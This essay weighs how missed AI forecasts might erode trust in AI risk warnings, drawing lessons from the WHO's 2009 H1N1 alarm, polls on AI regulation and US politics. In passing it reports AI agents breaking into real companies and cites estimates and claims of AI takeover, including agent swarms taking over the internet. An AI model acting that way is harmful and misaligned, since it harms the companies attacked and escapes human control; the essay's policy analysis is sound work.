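By this measure, the warnings that sound most frightening would often lose the least credit if they didn't come true. Redwood Research's estimate of a 20% chance of an AI takeover within ten years would lose little if none had happened by 2035. Amodei's estimate of a 70% to 80% chance of systems that match Nobel Prize winners by March 2029 would lose a good deal if none existed by then. If Musk meant 99% by "next year for sure", he would keep only about 1% of his credit when the prediction failed. Confident claims with dates therefore pose most of the danger to future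 warnings, and many of those claims are predictions about products.

Listeners should count successful forecasts too. If the 90% forecast comes true, trust in that forecaster should rise from 50% to 90%. They should also keep a record of the sceptics' claims. In the summer of 2025 Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as autocompleting code. That view is harder to maintain after OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accused the psychologist of having doubted at every stage since GPT-2 that AI would become more intelligent. Alexander is a partisan in this dispute, but his principle is fair.

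Amodei's missed date for programming is a reason to distrust his other dates. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a question that laboratory tests can partly answer. However, people do not always judge warnings separately. The Swiss who lost trust over swine flu also lost it over bird flu.

Few people will do this calculation, and most AI warnings don't include a probability, so listeners have to estimate one themselves.

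### How AI differs from H1N1

The H1N1 pandemic was a single episode that the WHO declared over in August 2010. By then countries had counted their deaths and critics could judge the warnings, and no later event would change that judgment for ten years. AI development has no such end point, and new evidence arrives every few months. In August 2025 the publication Transformer expected GPT-5's reception to make preparation seem less urgent to policymakers. About a year later, AI agents had broken into real companies, and the heads of the companies that made the agents and of their rivals were asking for a slowdown. If the disappointment over GPT-5 did cause alarm fatigue, it did not last long.

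Governments have also spent little on preparing for advanced AI, so there is less to be angry about. France paid €365 million for H1N1 vaccine, and most of the doses were left over. AI precautions have so far mostly meant testing models and delaying some of them, at the companies' expense. A long, compulsory slowdown would be much more expensive. If governments imposed one and the danger never appeared, critics could argue that patients had waited years for medicines that AI might have found.

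Companies are building enormous data centres, partly on the promise that much more powerful AI is near. If progress stalls, half-used data centres could become a visible surplus, as unwanted vaccine did in 2010. People might then blame the safety warnings as well as the sales forecasts, since in many cases the same executives made both.

The conflict of interest is also much more obvious than it was at the WHO. In 2010 journalists had to investigate to uncover lecture fees that drug companies had paid to some WHO advisers. With AI, the people giving the warning often own part of the company that makes the product. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the companies' pitch to investors now centers on the claim that AGI is near, and that talk of existential risk helps them by making flawed systems look all-powerful. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It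 Could Destroy the World*, was also unwilling to treat the industry as a trustworthy source.

Companies can benefit from seeming to hold a dangerous power, and large ones may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. But it would be odd for a company to want its own products known as deadly. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned to frighten Americans about the alternating current his competitor sold, and kept quiet about the dangers of his own system. Marketing also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who have given up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he accused it and OpenAI in September 2026 of "gambling with our lives".

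Their sincerity does not make them right. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had hardly questioned Coxon's claims because they assumed that people who build a technology know best where it is going. Engineers know things about their models that outsiders don't, but they have no special expertise in how governments, armies and markets would respond to a dangerous model, and any forecast of human extinction also depends on that response.

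### Signs of public disbelief

In the clearest comparison, public demand for AI regulation rose, whereas one would expect worry and demand for action to fall over time if people were tired of AI warnings. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025. Navigator advises progressive politicians on their messages, so it has an interest in the subject, but a majority of Republicans in its survey also wanted more regulation. The rise is modest, but larger than the roughly four points that chance alone could produce if each survey had about 1,000 respondents.

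Other polls that month recorded similar opinions but had no earlier figure for comparison. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, while only 8% thought AI was moving too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

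These answers do not show that people believe AGI is near. In a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, summarised in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone who ignores Amodei's forecasts can still want regulation because of electricity prices or a threatened job.

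There is no sign so far that missed predictions have made the public weary of AI warnings, but the polls are poorly suited to detecting such fatigue. In Switzerland, researchers questioned the same people before and after the H1N1 pandemic. Researchers doing the same for AI would have to ask people what they think of particular warnings, then ask them again after the predicted dates have passed.

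### Political penalties and the White House

French officials learned after 2010 that doing too much could ruin their reputations, but American politicians in 2026 had more reason to fear doing too little. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reported that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from his approach before the November midterm elections, though mainly over his support for data centres. It is still unknown whether voters will punish anyone for neglecting the risks of advanced AI.

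Trump called the AI warnings a "hoax", which is close to Wodarg's 2009 charge of a "faked pandemic". Both accuse the people giving the warnings of bad faith, an accusation that doesn't depend on how their earlier predictions turned out. Yet in September 2026 Trump also signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, under which the companies would police themselves. Because the accord is voluntary, it requires little of them, but it suggests that the White House thought the warnings had enough public support to need an answer.

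California legislation offers a rough test of whether the disappointment over GPT-5 mattered. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models, objecting that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. In September 2025, less than two months after GPT-5 came out, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Missed predictions do not explain this sequence, since expectations of AI were high when he vetoed the stricter bill and had dropped by the time he signed the milder one.

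Much opposition to AI regulation has nothing to do with fatigue and would persist even if every past warning had come true. Trump resists a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, an argument that becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks likewise warned in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. He and Sacks disagree about how harmful regulation would be.

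Sacks has also attacked the motives of people who warn about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars. Of all these statements, only his August 2025 post and Krishnan's statement rest on the claim that predictions had failed.

### Caution and cuts

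The WHO's critics suspected that it raised its next alarm late because it feared another embarrassment. By contrast, the people who warn about AI have mostly become louder. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews for an *MIT Technology Review* series on correcting AI hype, in which Hinton, Bengio and others explained why they were still worried. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Amodei said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. If no such swarm exists by September 2027, critics will have another missed date to cite.

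The laboratories have also acted on some warnings at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it stopped a training run that September. But OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened, so the case shows little about how a laboratory would treat a forecast. No one can count the researchers who kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Some people in the field say this fear is common, but even if they are right, it would leave hardly any record.

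Cuts to AI preparation are hard to find, because there were few budgets to cut. The closest American example came in June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials cited the need for innovation, and the change came two months before GPT-5 was released. As with the WHO's budget, a change of priorities explains it better than a false alarm does.

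### Applying the lessons of 2009

AI forecasters give probabilities more often than British officials did in 2009, but news reports do not always convey them accurately. According to Prospect, Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The Irish Times reported that one researcher put the chance at more than 10% by 2030. It seems to have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, which makes the forecast more alarming and likely to fail several years sooner.

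Forecasts of AI catastrophe also differ enormously. The Irish Times cited a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, and a larger study whose participants gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concluded that we can learn little about the world from such predictions because "we are clueless". She is right that nobody should treat them as measurements, but ignorance is no reason to assume the risk is zero. Even a 0.38% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, enough to justify considerable expense under the cost-loss rule.

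Forecasters can earn some trust on smaller questions. Countries now practise the WHO's severity assessment on ordinary flu seasons, and AI forecasters could similarly publish probabilities for things people can check within a year, such as the length of tasks AI can complete. A bad record on those would be a reason to give a forecaster's warnings about extinction less weight, though a good record would not prove those warnings right.

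Phase 6 showed that an alarm should measure danger. Some proposals for AI repeat the WHO's mistake by relying on the amount of computation used to train a model. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, a level that a freely available model from Meta had probably already passed without harming anyone. Computation is easy to measure, and regulators can use it to decide which models to examine. They should base any further action on tests of what a model can do, as the companies do in their own "High" and "critical" ratings. Those ratings would be more convincing if someone outside the companies assigned them.

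An AI law can have the equivalent of the break clause in Britain's contract with Baxter if it expires unless legislators renew it, or if it states in advance which test results would end a pause. People who warn about AI could make a similar commitment. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that they re-evaluate their whole approach if the world in 2028 still feels much as it did when the proposal appeared. That condition is hard to define beforehand, and the proposal did not define it precisely. Without a precise definition, each side will decide in 2028 that it was right. Some decisions also cannot be reversed, such as a company's decision to publish a model for anyone to download.

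Disclosing financial interests would help less than it might have helped the WHO, since Amodei and Altman are already known to run AI companies. Outsiders lack the evidence behind the warnings. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Such experts would need access to unreleased models and the right to publish their findings, and they should not depend on the companies for their income.

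The safest preparations are useful even if the predicted danger never arrives, as the masks of 2009 were. Better computer security protects hospitals and banks from human criminals as well as from AI agents, and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous genetic material would catch an attacker who had never used AI. A government could defend both measures after an unfulfilled warning. It could not defend a treaty to halt AI development in the same way, because the treaty would sacrifice a great deal if the danger was imaginary, though it might be indispensable if the danger was real.
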